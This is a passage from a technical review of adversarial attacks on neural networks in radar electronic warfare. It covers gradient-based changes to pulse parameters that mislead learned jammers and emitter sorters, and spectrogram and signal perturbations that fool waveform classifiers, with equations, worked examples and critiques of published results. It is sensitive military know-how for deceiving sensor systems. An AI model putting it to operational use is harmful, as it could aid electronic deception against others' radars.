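which is ordinary classification with the jammer's action as the label. In practice, the radar knows what it transmitted but not which pulses the jammer missed or which other radars it was receiving, so it can only approximate the observations. The surrogate is also reliable only near the situations in the record, while the attack deliberately moves the pulses away from them.

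Zhang and colleagues call their version parameter-guided behaviour cloning and describe the whole attack as black-box. But according to their abstract, the training also aligns the surrogate's parameters with the victim's. Read literally, this requires more than recorded behaviour. If the parameters are the network's weights, the attacker needs some access to them, and an attacker with full access would not need a surrogate. The phrase may mean something weaker.

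The attacker then uses the surrogate to compute gradients. Let p be the list of pulse parameters and a the action that the jammer would normally take. A natural loss is −log π(a | p), which grows as a becomes less likely.

For the update, Zhang and colleagues use adaptive moments. In the best-known method of this kind, Adam, the attacker keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

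m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
p ← p + αm/√v.

When successive gradients agree, m/√v is close to 1 or −1 and the parameter moves by nearly the full step α. When they alternate in sign, m shrinks towards zero and the parameter hardly moves, which damps oscillation. The attack uses large steps at first to progress quickly and smaller ones later to settle near the best point. After every step, it clips any parameter outside its permitted range to the nearest limit.

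According to the abstract, the chosen parameters disrupted the learned jammers and improved the radar's detection of targets under jamming, but it contains no figures for either effect. Detection performance is a better measure than a count of the jammer's wrong actions, because it also reflects some of the harm the unusual parameters do to the radar's own performance. But part of the gain could come from variety alone. A radar that picks parameters at random from the same ranges would also present the jammer with unfamiliar observations, so a comparison with such a radar is needed to measure how much the gradients add.

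The perturbation may also fail to transfer from the surrogate to the jammer. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) notes that iterated attacks tend to succeed more often than single-step attacks on the network used to compute them, but less often on a different network. Repeated steps can fit the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate that the jammer does not share.

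### A worked example

The invented radar transmits 1 µs pulses at 9,400 MHz, 1,000 µs apart. It can vary its frequency from 9,300 to 9,500 MHz, its pulse width from 0.5 to 2 µs and its interval from 900 to 1,100 µs. Let f, w and r be the frequency, width and interval, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across its range. The radar starts at f = 0.5, w = 0.33 and r = 0.5.

A toy surrogate has two actions, to jam or to wait. It computes the score

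z = 0.4f − 1.2w + 3r + 0.7

and jams with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start z is 2, so the probability is 0.88. The gradient of the loss is about −0.05 for frequency, 0.14 for width and −0.36 for interval. The radar should therefore lower its frequency, lengthen its pulses and shorten its interval. With the sign rule and a step of 0.3, each step changes these by 60 MHz, 0.45 µs and 60 µs.

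| | Frequency (MHz) | Width (µs) | Interval (µs) | Probability of jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,400 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.88 |
| After the first step | 9,340 | 1.45 | 940 | 0.65 |
| After the second step, before clipping | 9,280 | 1.90 | 880 | 0.32 |
| After the second step, clipped | 9,300 | 1.90 | 900 | 0.40 |

The second step takes the frequency and the interval past their limits, and clipping sets them back to those limits. This weakens the attack a little, but the surrogate now scores waiting above its other options.

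The score fell by 2.42. The interval accounts for 1.5 of this, the width for 0.72 and the 100 MHz shift in frequency for only 0.2. The sign rule changed the frequency anyway because it changes every parameter by the same share of its range. The choice of ranges therefore affects the result, and an attacker who wants to avoid unnecessary changes would leave the frequency alone.

All three changes are large. A perturbation spread over the 240 numbers of a sampled pulse can be tiny because many small effects add up, but here the attacker has only three numbers to change. A network that takes more pulses as input gives the attacker more numbers to change. The recogniser that Zuo and colleagues tested on satellite intercepts takes three values for each of 64 pulses, or 192 numbers, so smaller changes to each might be enough to mislead it.

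An attack on a signal's samples can use one limit for all of them, because they share a unit. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), for example, describes a black-box attack that changes no sample by more than ε. This bound respects the range of the transmitter's digital-to-analogue converter and is meant to hide the perturbation in noise and clutter. Pulse parameters have different units, such as megahertz and microseconds, so an attack on them needs a separate limit for each, and those limits should be based on what the radar has to do.

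### What the limits have to protect

Shortening the interval from 1,000 to 900 µs, as in the example, cuts the unambiguous range from 150 to 135 km. A longer interval extends this range, but the radar then sends fewer pulses at each target and can measure a smaller span of speeds without ambiguity.

A pulse's energy is its peak power multiplied by its width, so lengthening the pulse from 1 to 1.9 µs nearly doubles its energy. Shortening it to 0.5 µs halves the energy, which reduces the radar's detection range by about 16 per cent because range grows with the fourth root of energy. A longer pulse also increases the minimum range, because a radar that transmits and receives through one antenna usually cannot receive while it transmits. The nearest target it can detect is cτ/2 away, where c is the speed of light and τ is the pulse width, so the limit rises from 150 m at 1 µs to 285 m at 1.9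 µs. With a plain pulse, the smallest separation at which the radar can distinguish two targets grows by the same amount.

Arrival times must stay in order. If an attack may move each of them by up to 600 µs, it can shift the pulses at 2,000 and 3,000 µs to 2,600 and 2,400 µs, which puts the later pulse first. An attacker can avoid this by changing the intervals instead and keeping each above a minimum. If p₁, p₂, … are the intervals, pulse n arrives at

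tₙ = t₁ + p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁.

Changing one interval then moves every later pulse, so its gradient is the sum of theirs:

∂L/∂pₖ = ∂L/∂tₖ₊₁ + … + ∂L/∂t_N.

Limiting each pulse parameter separately can still allow an impossible combination. *Radar working mode recognition based on self-attention multi-kernel dilated convolution network* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists parameter ranges, drawn from open literature, for a simulated airborne radar. When the radar tracks a single target, its pulse interval is 5 to 200 µs and its pulse width is 1 to 20 µs. Clipping each value to its range would permit a 20 µs pulse every 5 µs, which is impossible because each pulse would outlast the interval. The table also limits the duty cycle, the share of time spent transmitting, to between 1 and 25 per cent. An attack would have to enforce that limit too, by adjusting width and interval together.

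Rescaled inputs can again make a large change look small. Sorting networks often take standardised inputs, in which each value is divided by its standard deviation across the training data. In the part of Gunn and colleagues' Turing dataset where the receiver covers all frequencies at once, the training set's standard deviations are about 9 seconds for arrival time, 3,300 MHz for frequency and 17 µs for pulse width. A perturbation of 0.01 on that scale changes frequency by 33 MHz or pulse width by 0.17 µs, which may be harmless, but it changes arrival time by 90,000 µs, or ninety of the invented radar's intervals. Agnihotri and Kaur had a related problem when they checked whether their sorter's output was physically plausible. Standardised directions and times gave ratios above 41,000, so they first converted the values back to degrees and microseconds.

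### From jammers to recognisers and sorters

Five literature searches, one of them in Chinese, found no published gradient attack on a network that classifies radars from pulse descriptor words (PDWs) or pulse intervals. The closest match was the 2023 work on concealed countermeasures, which perturbs signals to fool networks that classify time-frequency images. None of the searches was specifically for attacks on learned sorters.

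The calculation would be straightforward for a recogniser like that of Zuo and colleagues. Obtaining a good surrogate is harder because, without jamming to record, there are no demonstrations to train it on.

A sorter adds other difficulties. Ordinary gradients do not pass through the separate clustering program that Agnihotri and Kaur use. An attacker could work around this by choosing parameters that move the network's lists of numbers for the radar's own pulses further apart, in the hope that the program then puts those pulses in different groups. But each window also contains pulses from other radars, which the attacker can neither control nor predict, and the sorter also measures direction.

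Published tests of neural networks that recognise radars measure the effects of missing pulses, stray pulses and radar modes absent from the training data, rather than those of pulse parameters chosen to mislead the network.

### Recognisers under random damage

The 2023 study of ten simulated emitters by Wu and colleagues uses the term "adversarial learning", but for a training method and not an attack. During training, generators make noisy copies of each sequence of intervals by adding pulses, dropping pulses and disturbing the timing. The network extracts features h from the original and h⁺ from the copy. One output names the emitter, and another tries to tell which noise conditions the sequence came from. Training minimises

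L_emitter + α‖h − h⁺‖² − βL_noise,

where α and β are weights. The minus sign rewards features that make the noise conditions hard to recognise, and the middle term pulls the features of the original and its copy together.

The plain convolutional network scored 92.5 per cent on data damaged like its training data, but only 85.6 per cent on cleaner data with fewer missing pulses, fewer stray pulses and smaller timing errors. It had apparently learned the damage in its training data as well as the features of the radars. The new method scored 94.0 and 92.7 per cent in the same two conditions.

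In the harshest conditions, the method was 85.0 per cent accurate for wobbling intervals, but only 67.9 per cent for constant ones and 59.1 per cent for jittered ones. Wu and colleagues explain that constant and jittered intervals are easy to confuse when many pulses are missing or false. A radar with a constant interval might therefore need only a little deliberate jitter to be mistaken for a jittered type, though nobody has measured how much.

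The mode recogniser of Zhang, He and colleagues tolerated more damage. It takes the arrival time, amplitude, frequency and width of each of 512 pulses and outputs one of seven modes of the simulated airborne radar. Its convolutional layers compare pulses that are increasingly far apart, and an attention layer then weights the features. The simulation assumes that an earlier stage has sorted the pulses correctly.

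Zhang, He and colleagues trained the network with 0 or 10 per cent of pulses missing and a stray rate of 0 or 10 per cent, then tested it with both rates as high as 50 per cent. Accuracy averaged 95.11 per cent. It peaked at 99.14 per cent and fell to 88.23 per cent when both rates were 50 per cent. Five of the six networks used for comparison scored above 95 per cent on validation data with the same rates as the training data, but the accuracy of all six dropped sharply as the rates rose.

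The new network's robustness made it slightly less accurate than its competitors when there was little damage. Replacing its widely spaced convolutions with ordinary ones improved accuracy at damage rates up to 20 per cent but reduced it at higher rates.

The errors were mostly between similar modes, such as velocity search and one range-search mode. Both use pulses of 1 to 2 µs at intervals of 4 to 10 µs, around 10 GHz, but the range search switches between groups of pulses with different intervals and frequencies. An operator could blur this distinction by making the groups more alike, though the radar would then measure range somewhat less well.

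### Sorters under random damage

Agnihotri and Kaur's sorter groups pulses by similarity, so it can sort pulses from radars it has never encountered. They adapted the approach from a 2025 sorter by Gunn, Hosford and others, which achieved an adjusted mutual information of 0.882 on its own simulated data. Adjusted mutual information measures how well two groupings agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would give.

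In stress tests, Agnihotri and Kaur simulated 200 streams of five emitters for each level of damage. F1 was 0.83 for undamaged streams and 0.75 with 30 per cent of pulses missing. With 30 per cent stray pulses it was 0.81, perhaps because the clustering program can set isolated pulses aside as noise. With missing pulses, stray pulses and timing errors combined, it was 0.73. Scores varied far more from stream to stream than between levels of damage, with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

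Choosing the best version of the network by physical plausibility made little difference on the Turing data. Favouring steady directions gave an F1 of 0.579 and favouring regular intervals gave 0.555, compared with 0.581 with neither. Favouring regular intervals could also help a deceptive radar. In the equal-sum stagger of 200, 500 and 700 µs, the two false trains have constant intervals while the true one does not, so the wrong answer would score as more plausible.

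Two other recent sorters assign pulses only to radars in their training data. *WVEmbs with its Masking* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a contest dataset of twelve radars, ten of which have similar frequencies and pulse widths. It represents each value by a set of repeating ramps of different lengths, somewhat like the hands of a clock. The short ramps capture small differences, and the long ones overall size. During training, the method sometimes replaces the long ramps with random numbers, so that the network has to use finer patterns instead of rough values.

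In three simulated test scenes, this sorter's F1 scores were 69.9, 83.5 and 88.7 per cent with the random replacement, and 69.4, 80.1 and 84.1 per cent without it. The replacement may help against missing or unusual values, but the short ramps could make the sorter vulnerable to attack, because a tiny change in frequency can move a pulse a long way along them.

*Virtual PRI-Assisted Radar Signal Sorting With a Dual-Path Network* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sorter that can recognise known radars in new modes. It first divides the pulses into about 100 small clusters, many more than there are radars, so that each is likely to contain one mode of one radar. The time between neighbouring pulses in a cluster is a "virtual" interval, the sum of one or more true intervals. A missing pulse merges two virtual intervals into a longer one, which is still a sum of true intervals.

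A network then assigns each cluster to a radar in two ways. One path examines a run of pulses together, while the other examines each pulse separately and averages the results. The sorter normally uses the first path's answer, but switches to the second's if the features lie too far from the averages for the training radars.

Wu, Chen and colleagues dropped 10 per cent of the simulated pulses and tested the sorter on both modes from the training set and new ones. The path that examines runs of pulses was 7 points more accurate than the other path on familiar modes, but 1 point less accurate on new ones because the timing patterns it had learned no longer applied. Using both paths worked best in each case. They did not systematically test extreme numbers of stray pulses or severe measurement errors, which they list as a limitation.

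### Why random tests do not measure resistance to attack

A stress test adds random damage δ to the input x and measures the average loss, E[L(f(x + δ), y)]. An attacker looks for the largest loss that any change the radar can make would cause, max L(f(x + δ), y). If harmful changes are rare, the average loss can be low even when the maximum is high.

Deliberately omitting pulses can mislead a recogniser more than losing the same share at random. If a receiver misses half the invented radar's pulses at random, about half the remaining gaps are 1,000 µs, a quarter are 2,000 µs and an eighth are 3,000 µs, so the original interval is still easy to find. If the radar instead leaves out every second pulse, every gap is 2,000 µs. A recogniser that knows this radar by its 1,000 µs interval could easily mistake it for another type.

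If each of 20 pulses has an even chance of going missing, a strictly alternating pattern occurs about once in 500,000 trials, so a test on a few hundred or a few thousand streams will almost certainly not include it. The radar can produce this pattern at any time, but doing so halves both the energy it puts on each target and the span of speeds it can measure without ambiguity.

In the simulations by Zhang, He and colleagues, stray pulses have random times, amplitudes, frequencies and widths, so many of them do not fit the pulse train and a network can learn to discount them. But a radar that adds its own extra pulses can give them exactly the same frequency and width as the others, and place them where they disturb the timing most.

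In tests, the classical sorter CDIF coped well with random losses but failed completely on the equal-sum cycles of Xie and colleagues. This shows that results on the two kinds of test can differ greatly, although it is not direct evidence about neural sorters, which may fail on different patterns.

Random damage to the pulse train also makes the attacker's job harder, because the attacker controls which pulses the radar sends but not which ones the receiver detects. If an attack depends on ten particular pulses all arriving and the receiver misses a fifth of pulses at random, it will work only about 11 per cent of the time. A practical attack therefore needs a pattern that survives the losses, such as leaving out every second pulse. Further losses then turn some gaps of 2,000 µs into 4,000 or 6,000 µs but never restore the original 1,000 µs interval.

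## An attack on classifiers of low-probability-of-intercept waveforms

A radar can also mislead networks by altering the waveform inside each pulse. Many networks that classify the modulation of a low-probability-of-intercept (LPI) waveform take an image of the pulse as input rather than its samples. An attacker can compute a damaging change to the image fairly easily, but must then find a signal that produces the altered image.

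### From a pulse to an image

The image is often a spectrogram, which researchers compute with the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). For slice m of the signal and frequency k, its value is

X(m, k) = Σₙ x[n] w[n − mR] e^(−2πjkn/N),

where x holds the samples, w is a window N samples long that fades each slice towards its ends, and R is the step from one slice to the next. Each X(m, k) is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase. The spectrogram shows the magnitude as brightness or colour and leaves out the phase.

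A longer slice separates closer frequencies but blurs any changes within it. A 5 µs slice separates frequencies about 0.2 MHz apart, while a 0.5 µs slice separates only those about 2 MHz apart. In *Intra-pulse Modulation Recognition of LPI Radar Signals Based on Improved MobileNet*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) get a sharper image from a smoothed form of the Wigner–Ville distribution, which compares the signal with itself on either side of each instant. Without smoothing, this transform adds false patterns between the real ones. They then convert the image to grey, filter out noise, crop it to the pulse and resize it to 224 by 224 pixels.

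A chirp, or steady frequency sweep, appears as a slanted line. A Costas code jumps between frequencies in an irregular order, using each once, and appears as a scatter of short level dashes. *Sig2text, a Vision-Language Model for Non-Cooperative Radar Signal Parsing* (Feng, Jiang and Tang, 2025) gives an example with eleven frequencies 1 MHz apart, in the order 7, 6, 2, 10, 1, 4, 8, 9, 11, 5, 3. If one copy of such a pattern slides over another in time and frequency, no more than one dash lines up until the whole pattern does. The radar's matched filter therefore has a sharp peak in both range and speed.

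A Barker code stays at one frequency. It divides the pulse into as many as 13 equal parts and reverses the phase of some of them, in a pattern that keeps the filter's sidelobes low. The image shows a level line with faint marks at the reversals. The marks appear because the two halves of a slice that straddles a reversal partly cancel at the radar's frequency, and the energy moves to frequencies on either side.

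The polyphase codes, Frank and P1 to P4, are the hardest waveforms to tell apart. They change phase in many small steps that approximate a chirp, so their images all resemble a slanted line.

### How well networks recognise the waveforms

Recent classifiers do well on simulated pulses even in heavy noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the signal and the noise have equal power, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the signal's power. Besides the two studies above, *Deep Learning Models Applied in Automatic Modulation Classification of Radar Signals* (Abissamra, Leite and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that take I/Q samples directly, and the AIMC-Spec benchmark of Cocks and colleagues gives results for five earlier designs.

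| Study | Input | Classes | Samples per pulse | Accuracy of the best network tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | spectrogram | 13 | 5,000 to 10,000 | 99.9% at 0 dB, over 94% at −10 dB |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | smoothed Wigner–Ville image | 12 | not stated | 97.2% at −10 dB (standard MobileNetV2) |
| Abissamra and colleagues | I/Q samples | 11 | 1,024 | 90% at −2.7 dB |
| Cocks and colleagues | spectrogram | 30 | 25 to 900 | 57.4% at −6 dB, 74.3% at +6 dB |

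The noise levels in the table are not directly comparable, because the signal-to-noise ratio compares power and does not depend on pulse length. At −10 dB, a pulse of 7,500 samples carries 750 times the average energy of one noise sample. An average AIMC-Spec pulse at −6 dB carries only about 116 times as much, so it is harder to recognise even though the stated noise is lower. About a quarter of the benchmark's pulses are also shorter than one slice of its spectrograms, so the image shows little of how their frequency or phase changed.

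The number and choice of classes also affect accuracy. With only the 15 frequency-modulated types, the best network on AIMC-Spec scored 81.2 per cent at −6 dB and 91.3 per cent at +6 dB. The network's designers had reported 91.2 per cent at −10 dB on their own set of 12 types. Part of that drop may come from the input, because Cocks and colleagues gave all five networks ordinary spectrograms instead of the transforms their designers chose.

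In one study that Huang and colleagues review, a network mistook about 27 per cent of P1 codes for P4. Abissamra and colleagues found that P1 was the hardest for their recurrent network to classify and P4 the hardest for their convolutional network. All four studies in the table used simulated signals.

### Changing the image

The first attacks on such classifiers changed the signal's samples. In *Adversarial Deception on Deep-Learning Based Radio Waveforms Classification*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2021) attacked a network for radar and communication waveforms with a saliency map, which ranks the input values by their influence on the network's answer. In the best-known saliency-map method, the attacker alters only the values whose change would raise the score of a chosen wrong class while lowering the combined score of the others. According to the abstract, which gives no figures, accuracy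 fell in simulation for both strong and weak signals. Sharp changes to a few samples put brief spikes in the pulse, which a real transmitter would probably smooth out.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues moved the attack to images in *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023), targeting a receiver that classifies colour spectrograms. As far as they knew, nobody had yet attacked radar classifiers that use time-frequency images.

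Their image attack, DITIMI-FGSM, adds three techniques from image recognition to the fast gradient sign method. In each round it may first distort the current image at random, for example by resizing it and padding the edges. It then computes the gradient of the loss L, blurs it with a small kernel W and adds it to a running total g, which keeps a share μ of its earlier value:

g ← μg + (W ∗ ∇L)/‖W ∗ ∇L‖₁
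x ← clip(x + α · sign(g)).

Here ∗ stands for convolution. Dividing by the sum of absolute values gives every round's gradient equal weight. Each step changes a pixel value by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, and clipping keeps the total change within 10.

All three techniques are meant to improve transfer. The random distortions make the perturbation less likely to depend on quirks of the surrogate, and the running total steadies its direction. Blurring the gradient is roughly equivalent to averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the image. This makes some physical sense for a spectrogram, because a horizontal shift means a different arrival time and a vertical shift means a different frequency, and a radar's operator has to allow for small errors in both.

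However, the attack outputs only an image, and often one that no received signal would produce. The colour scale assigns one colour to each signal strength, but the attack changes a pixel's red, green and blue values separately, so most altered pixels have colours that are not on the scale. To use this attack as it stands, the radar's operator would need access to the image inside the receiver.

### Getting back to a signal

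The inverse STFT requires complex numbers, but an image of magnitudes contains only their distances from zero. A magnitude of 5 could come from 3 + 4j, 5, −5 or any other complex number at that distance. These numbers differ in phase, which determines whether the waves in overlapping slices reinforce or cancel each other, so wrong phases give a different signal.

With enough overlap between slices, the magnitudes usually determine the signal apart from one overall phase, and iterative algorithms can estimate the missing phases, so Ma and colleagues go too far in calling the recovery impossible. But overlap also constrains an attacker, because neighbouring slices share samples and their values have to be consistent. An arbitrarily altered spectrogram therefore generally matches no signal.

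Ma and colleagues get round the missing phases by keeping the complex numbers. Their second algorithm, STDS, works as follows:

1. Compute the STFT of the signal and store the real part R and the imaginary part I of every value.
2. Compute the magnitudes, turn them into a colour image and classify it with the surrogate.
3. Carry the gradient of the loss back through the colour scale to R and I.
4. Move R and I a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat from the second step.
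5. Recombine R and I, apply the inverse STFT and subtract the original signal to obtain the perturbation.

With M = √(R² + I²) for the magnitude, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂R = (∂L/∂M)(R/M) and ∂L/∂I = (∂L/∂M)(I/M).

The changes to R and I are thus in the same proportion as R and I themselves. If a value is 3 + 4j and ∂L/∂M is 0.5, a step of size 1 turns it into 3.3 + 4.4j. The magnitude grows from 5 to 5.5 and the phase stays the same. So the algorithm in effect changes only the magnitudes, unless a step takes a magnitude through zero, although it could in principle change the phases too.

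Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack*, explicitly reuse the phases in an attack on a network that finds signals in wideband recordings. They found that converting a signal to the time-frequency domain and back changed it by 4.7 per cent on average, even without an attack. When projected gradient descent changed the magnitudes by 2 per cent, the signal changed by 9.7 per cent. Their slices overlapped by only 48 of 2,048 samples and faded towards the ends, which probably made the conversion back less accurate.

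Inconsistent slices are also a problem for STDS. The inverse STFT has to reconcile them, so the spectrogram that the receiver computes from the resulting signal may not match the one that fooled the surrogate. To show how a receiver would respond, the attack must be tested on new spectrograms computed from the finished signals, but Ma and colleagues do not state whether they did this or measured success on the altered spectrograms.

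An attacker can avoid the mismatch by optimising the samples themselves. The STFT is linear, so the gradient passes through it easily. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes an attack that optimises an I/Q waveform directly. The attacker transmits the waveform in a continuous loop, and random time shifts during the optimisation make it work wherever in the loop the detector starts recording. The attack targets a detector of drones' radio signals, but a radar could use the same calculation.

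STDS also computes the perturbation from one received signal, including its noise, which a radar's operator could not know exactly in advance. It doesn't average the gradient over other noise samples, so the perturbation may fail when the noise is different.

### What the 2023 experiment measured

Ma and colleagues simulated three waveforms (Barker, Costas and chirp) at signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 10 dB. They used five networks as surrogates, from GoogLeNet with 5.6 million parameters to VGG11 with 114 million. The victims were four smaller networks of the kind used on mobile devices. One of them, MobileNetV2, later recognised 12 waveforms well in tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues. An attack counted as successful if the network misclassified the altered input.

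These are some of the success rates in per cent:

| Surrogate | Attack | On the surrogate itself | ShuffleNet | MobileNet | EfficientNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | projected gradient descent | 100 | 23.5 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 9.2 |
| GoogLeNet | DITIMI-FGSM (image) | 100 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
| GoogLeNet | STDS (signal) | 100 | 67 | 54 | 67 | 63 |
| ResNet-18 | DITIMI-FGSM (image) | 100 | 66.7 | 46.8 | 84.0 | 66.7 |
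| ResNet-18 | STDS (signal) | 80 | 53 | 47 | 32 | 63 |
| VGG11 | DITIMI-FGSM (image) | 100 | 66.6 | 39.0 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| VGG11 | STDS (signal) | 100 | 65 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

With full access, the image attack fooled all five surrogates every time, and STDS fooled them 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Across all 20 pairs of surrogate and victim, the average transfer rate was 63.3 per cent for the image attack and 58.8 per cent for STDS, compared with 35.1 per cent for ordinary projected gradient descent without the added techniques. Ma and colleagues did not break the results down by noise level.

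### Why so many rates are close to two thirds

Of the 40 transfer rates for the two new attacks, 21 lie within one percentage point of 66.7 per cent, and only two are more than a point above it. The other three attacks never exceeded 66.7 per cent on these victims. Success on the surrogates often reached 100 per cent, so something seems to have kept most of the transfer rates from rising above two thirds.

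The likely reason is the number of classes. If a test contains three waveforms in equal numbers, a network that gives every input the same label is wrong two thirds of the time. This is an inference, since Ma and colleagues do not state that the test set was balanced or show which wrong answers the networks gave. However, most of the rates for the image attacks are multiples of 1/600, which fits a test of 200 images per waveform.

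A confusion matrix, which counts the answers for each true class, would settle the question. Here are two invented examples with 200 images of each waveform, both with a success rate of 66.7 per cent:

| True waveform | One answer for everything (Barker / Costas / chirp) | Scattered answers (Barker / Costas / chirp) |
|---|---|---|
| Barker | 200 / 0 / 0 | 67 / 67 / 66 |
| Costas | 200 / 0 / 0 | 67 / 66 / 67 |
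| Chirp | 200 / 0 / 0 | 66 / 67 / 67 |

In both cases the network's answer is useless to the receiver, but the consequences for the radar differ. If the network calls everything a Barker code, the attack hides a chirp every time and never hides a Barker code. If its answers are scattered, any radar has a two-thirds chance of being misnamed on each pulse, and an analyst who sees the names change from pulse to pulse might suspect interference. An experiment with more classes would make the pattern easier to recognise, because giving every signal the same answer would produce an error rate of 91.7 per cent with 12 classes and 96.7 per cent with 30.

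Some results are well above two thirds, and a single answer cannot explain those. Image perturbations computed on VGG11 fooled VGG13 96.8 per cent of the time, and those computed on VGG13 fooled VGG11 91.2 per cent of the time. STDS reached 82 and 75 per cent on the same pairs. These results are better evidence that perturbations transfer, but only between networks of nearly the same design. Even within the VGG family, image perturbations computed on VGG19 fooled VGG11 only 16.2 per cent of the time.

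### The missing comparison with random noise

Ma and colleagues did not test how often equally strong random noise would fool the attacked classifiers. They also did not report accuracy on unaltered images, so some of the counted successes could be errors the classifiers would have made without the attack.

The success rates hint at how accurately the networks classified the unaltered images. Ma and colleagues included the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change, just large enough to fool the surrogate. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, the attack never fooled ShuffleNet or DenseNet and fooled MobileNet 0.3 per cent of the time. These three networks must have classified almost all the original images correctly, unless the perturbations happened to correct their errors. EfficientNet misclassified 55.6 per cent of the same altered images. It may have been inaccurate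 to begin with, or sensitive to almost any change.

The lack of a noise test is more serious because of another result. With ConvNeXt as the surrogate, the single-step attack fooled ConvNeXt itself only 5 per cent of the time, but MobileNet 56.7 per cent and EfficientNet 66.2 per cent. A perturbation that barely affects the network it was designed for probably does not exploit a weakness that the networks share. MobileNet and EfficientNet may simply have reacted to the disturbance. The training signals contained noise, but that noise passed through the STFT and the colour scale. Changes made directly to the colours look different, and the networks were not trained to ignore them.

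Li and colleagues did run such a comparison on their wideband detector. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and labelling signals, was 0.815 on clean recordings. Their projected gradient descent attack reduced it to 0.534, while random noise of the same strength in the spectrogram left it nearly unchanged at 0.820. But they had full access to the detector, so their result doesn't show how much of the transfer in the 2023 experiment came from the calculation.

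### Later attacks on radar signals

In a July 2024 paper, An and colleagues also iteratively alter a spectrogram to generate radar signals that modulation recognition networks misclassify. They convert the spectrogram into a signal with an improved inverse STFT, and according to the abstract, the radar can still compress the echoes.

Other researchers have applied similar methods to jamming, where the jammer attacks the radar's neural network. *Radar Jamming Waveform Optimization Method Based on Self Adaption* (2024) describes a search for the smallest perturbation that makes the radar misidentify the type of jamming, and reports simulated tests on three common families of image network.

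*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, from October 2026, gives much more detailed transfer results for networks that take I/Q samples. The simulated test had ten types of jamming, and each of the nine networks correctly identified more than 98 per cent of the unaltered signals. In each of 20 rounds, the attack averages the gradient over ten random versions of the signal. It cuts each version into three segments, shifts each segment slightly in time, and either adds noise to the segment or rotates its phase.

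The average transfer rate over 72 pairs of networks was 67.0 per cent, compared with 56.7 per cent for the best of eight existing attacks. The resemblance to the 2023 figures is a coincidence, because with ten equally common classes a network that gave the same answer for every signal would produce a rate of 90 per cent. When the three ingredients of DITIMI-FGSM were tested separately, momentum reached 43.6 per cent and random input changes 44.4 per cent. Blurring the gradient helps attacks on images, but on these samples it reached only 30.3 per cent, less than the 40.5 per cent of the plain single-step attack.

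Transfer again depended on the type of network. Perturbations computed on convolutional networks fooled recurrent networks 76.9 per cent of the time but transformers only 52.7 per cent. Those computed on recurrent networks fooled transformers 42.6 per cent of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which type of network the receiver uses therefore cannot rely on achieving the average transfer rate.

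## Waveforms that evade a network and still work as radar

The 2023 attack on spectrogram classifiers counted as successful when the network misclassified a signal. A radar's operator also needs the altered pulse to find targets. Some of the loss in radar performance from altering the pulse can be calculated.

### What a changed pulse costs the radar

Let s be the samples of the original pulse, E their total energy and δ the perturbation. If the radar's matched filter still holds the original pulse, its output at the peak is

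Σ s*(s + δ) = E + Σ s*δ,

where s* is the complex conjugate of s. When the perturbation is uncorrelated with the pulse, the second sum is zero and the perturbation adds nothing to the peak. It still uses energy. If r is its energy as a share of E, the altered pulse contains (1 + r)E, and a transmitter with a fixed energy budget has to turn the whole pulse down to make room. The power of the peak then falls by

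10 log₁₀(1 + r) decibels.

This mismatch loss is 0.04 dB when r is 1 per cent and 0.41 dB when it is 10 per cent. A perturbation that is partly correlated with the pulse can cause a slightly larger loss, up to 0.46 dB when r is 10 per cent.

Sidelobes are a bigger risk than mismatch loss. For example, the perturbation could be a copy of the pulse at a tenth of the amplitude, delayed by 10 µs. If the pulse sweeps through a wide band, the delayed copy is almost uncorrelated with the original, so the mismatch loss is only 0.04 dB. But every target has a ghost 1.5 km behind it, 20 dB weaker than the real echo. Updating the filter's stored copy of the pulse to include the perturbation recovers the 0.04 dB but adds a second ghost, 1.5 km in front of the target.

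If the perturbation resembles random noise instead, the filter spreads its energy thinly over all delays. The average level is r divided by the time-bandwidth product, which is the length of the pulse multiplied by its bandwidth. The 50 µs BladeSEI pulse sweeps through 40 MHz, so its time-bandwidth product is 2,000. For that pulse, the costs are:

| Perturbation's share of energy | Mismatch loss | Loss of detection range | Added sidelobes if the energy spreads out | Added sidelobe if it gathers at one delay |
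|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 dB | 0.2% | 53 dB below the peak | 20 dB below |
| 10% | 0.41 dB | 2.4% | 43 dB below | 10 dB below |
| 50% | 1.76 dB | 9.6% | 36 dB below | 3 dB below |

The result of a gradient attack can fall anywhere between the last two columns, because the basic calculation does not limit the perturbation's effect on the filter's output. Two perturbations with the same ε and mismatch loss may add sidelobes that differ by more than 30 dB.

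### What the transmitter can send

An attack on I/Q samples also assumes that the transmitter can reproduce any pair of values, which a long-range radar usually can't. Sahin, McCormick and colleagues explain in *CPM-based Tunable Phase-Attached Radar-Communications (PARC)* that such a radar runs its power amplifier in saturation, at full output for the whole pulse, to put as much energy as possible on the target. The amplitude therefore has to stay constant, so the designer can change only the phase, which must vary smoothly to keep the pulse from spilling into neighbouring frequencies.

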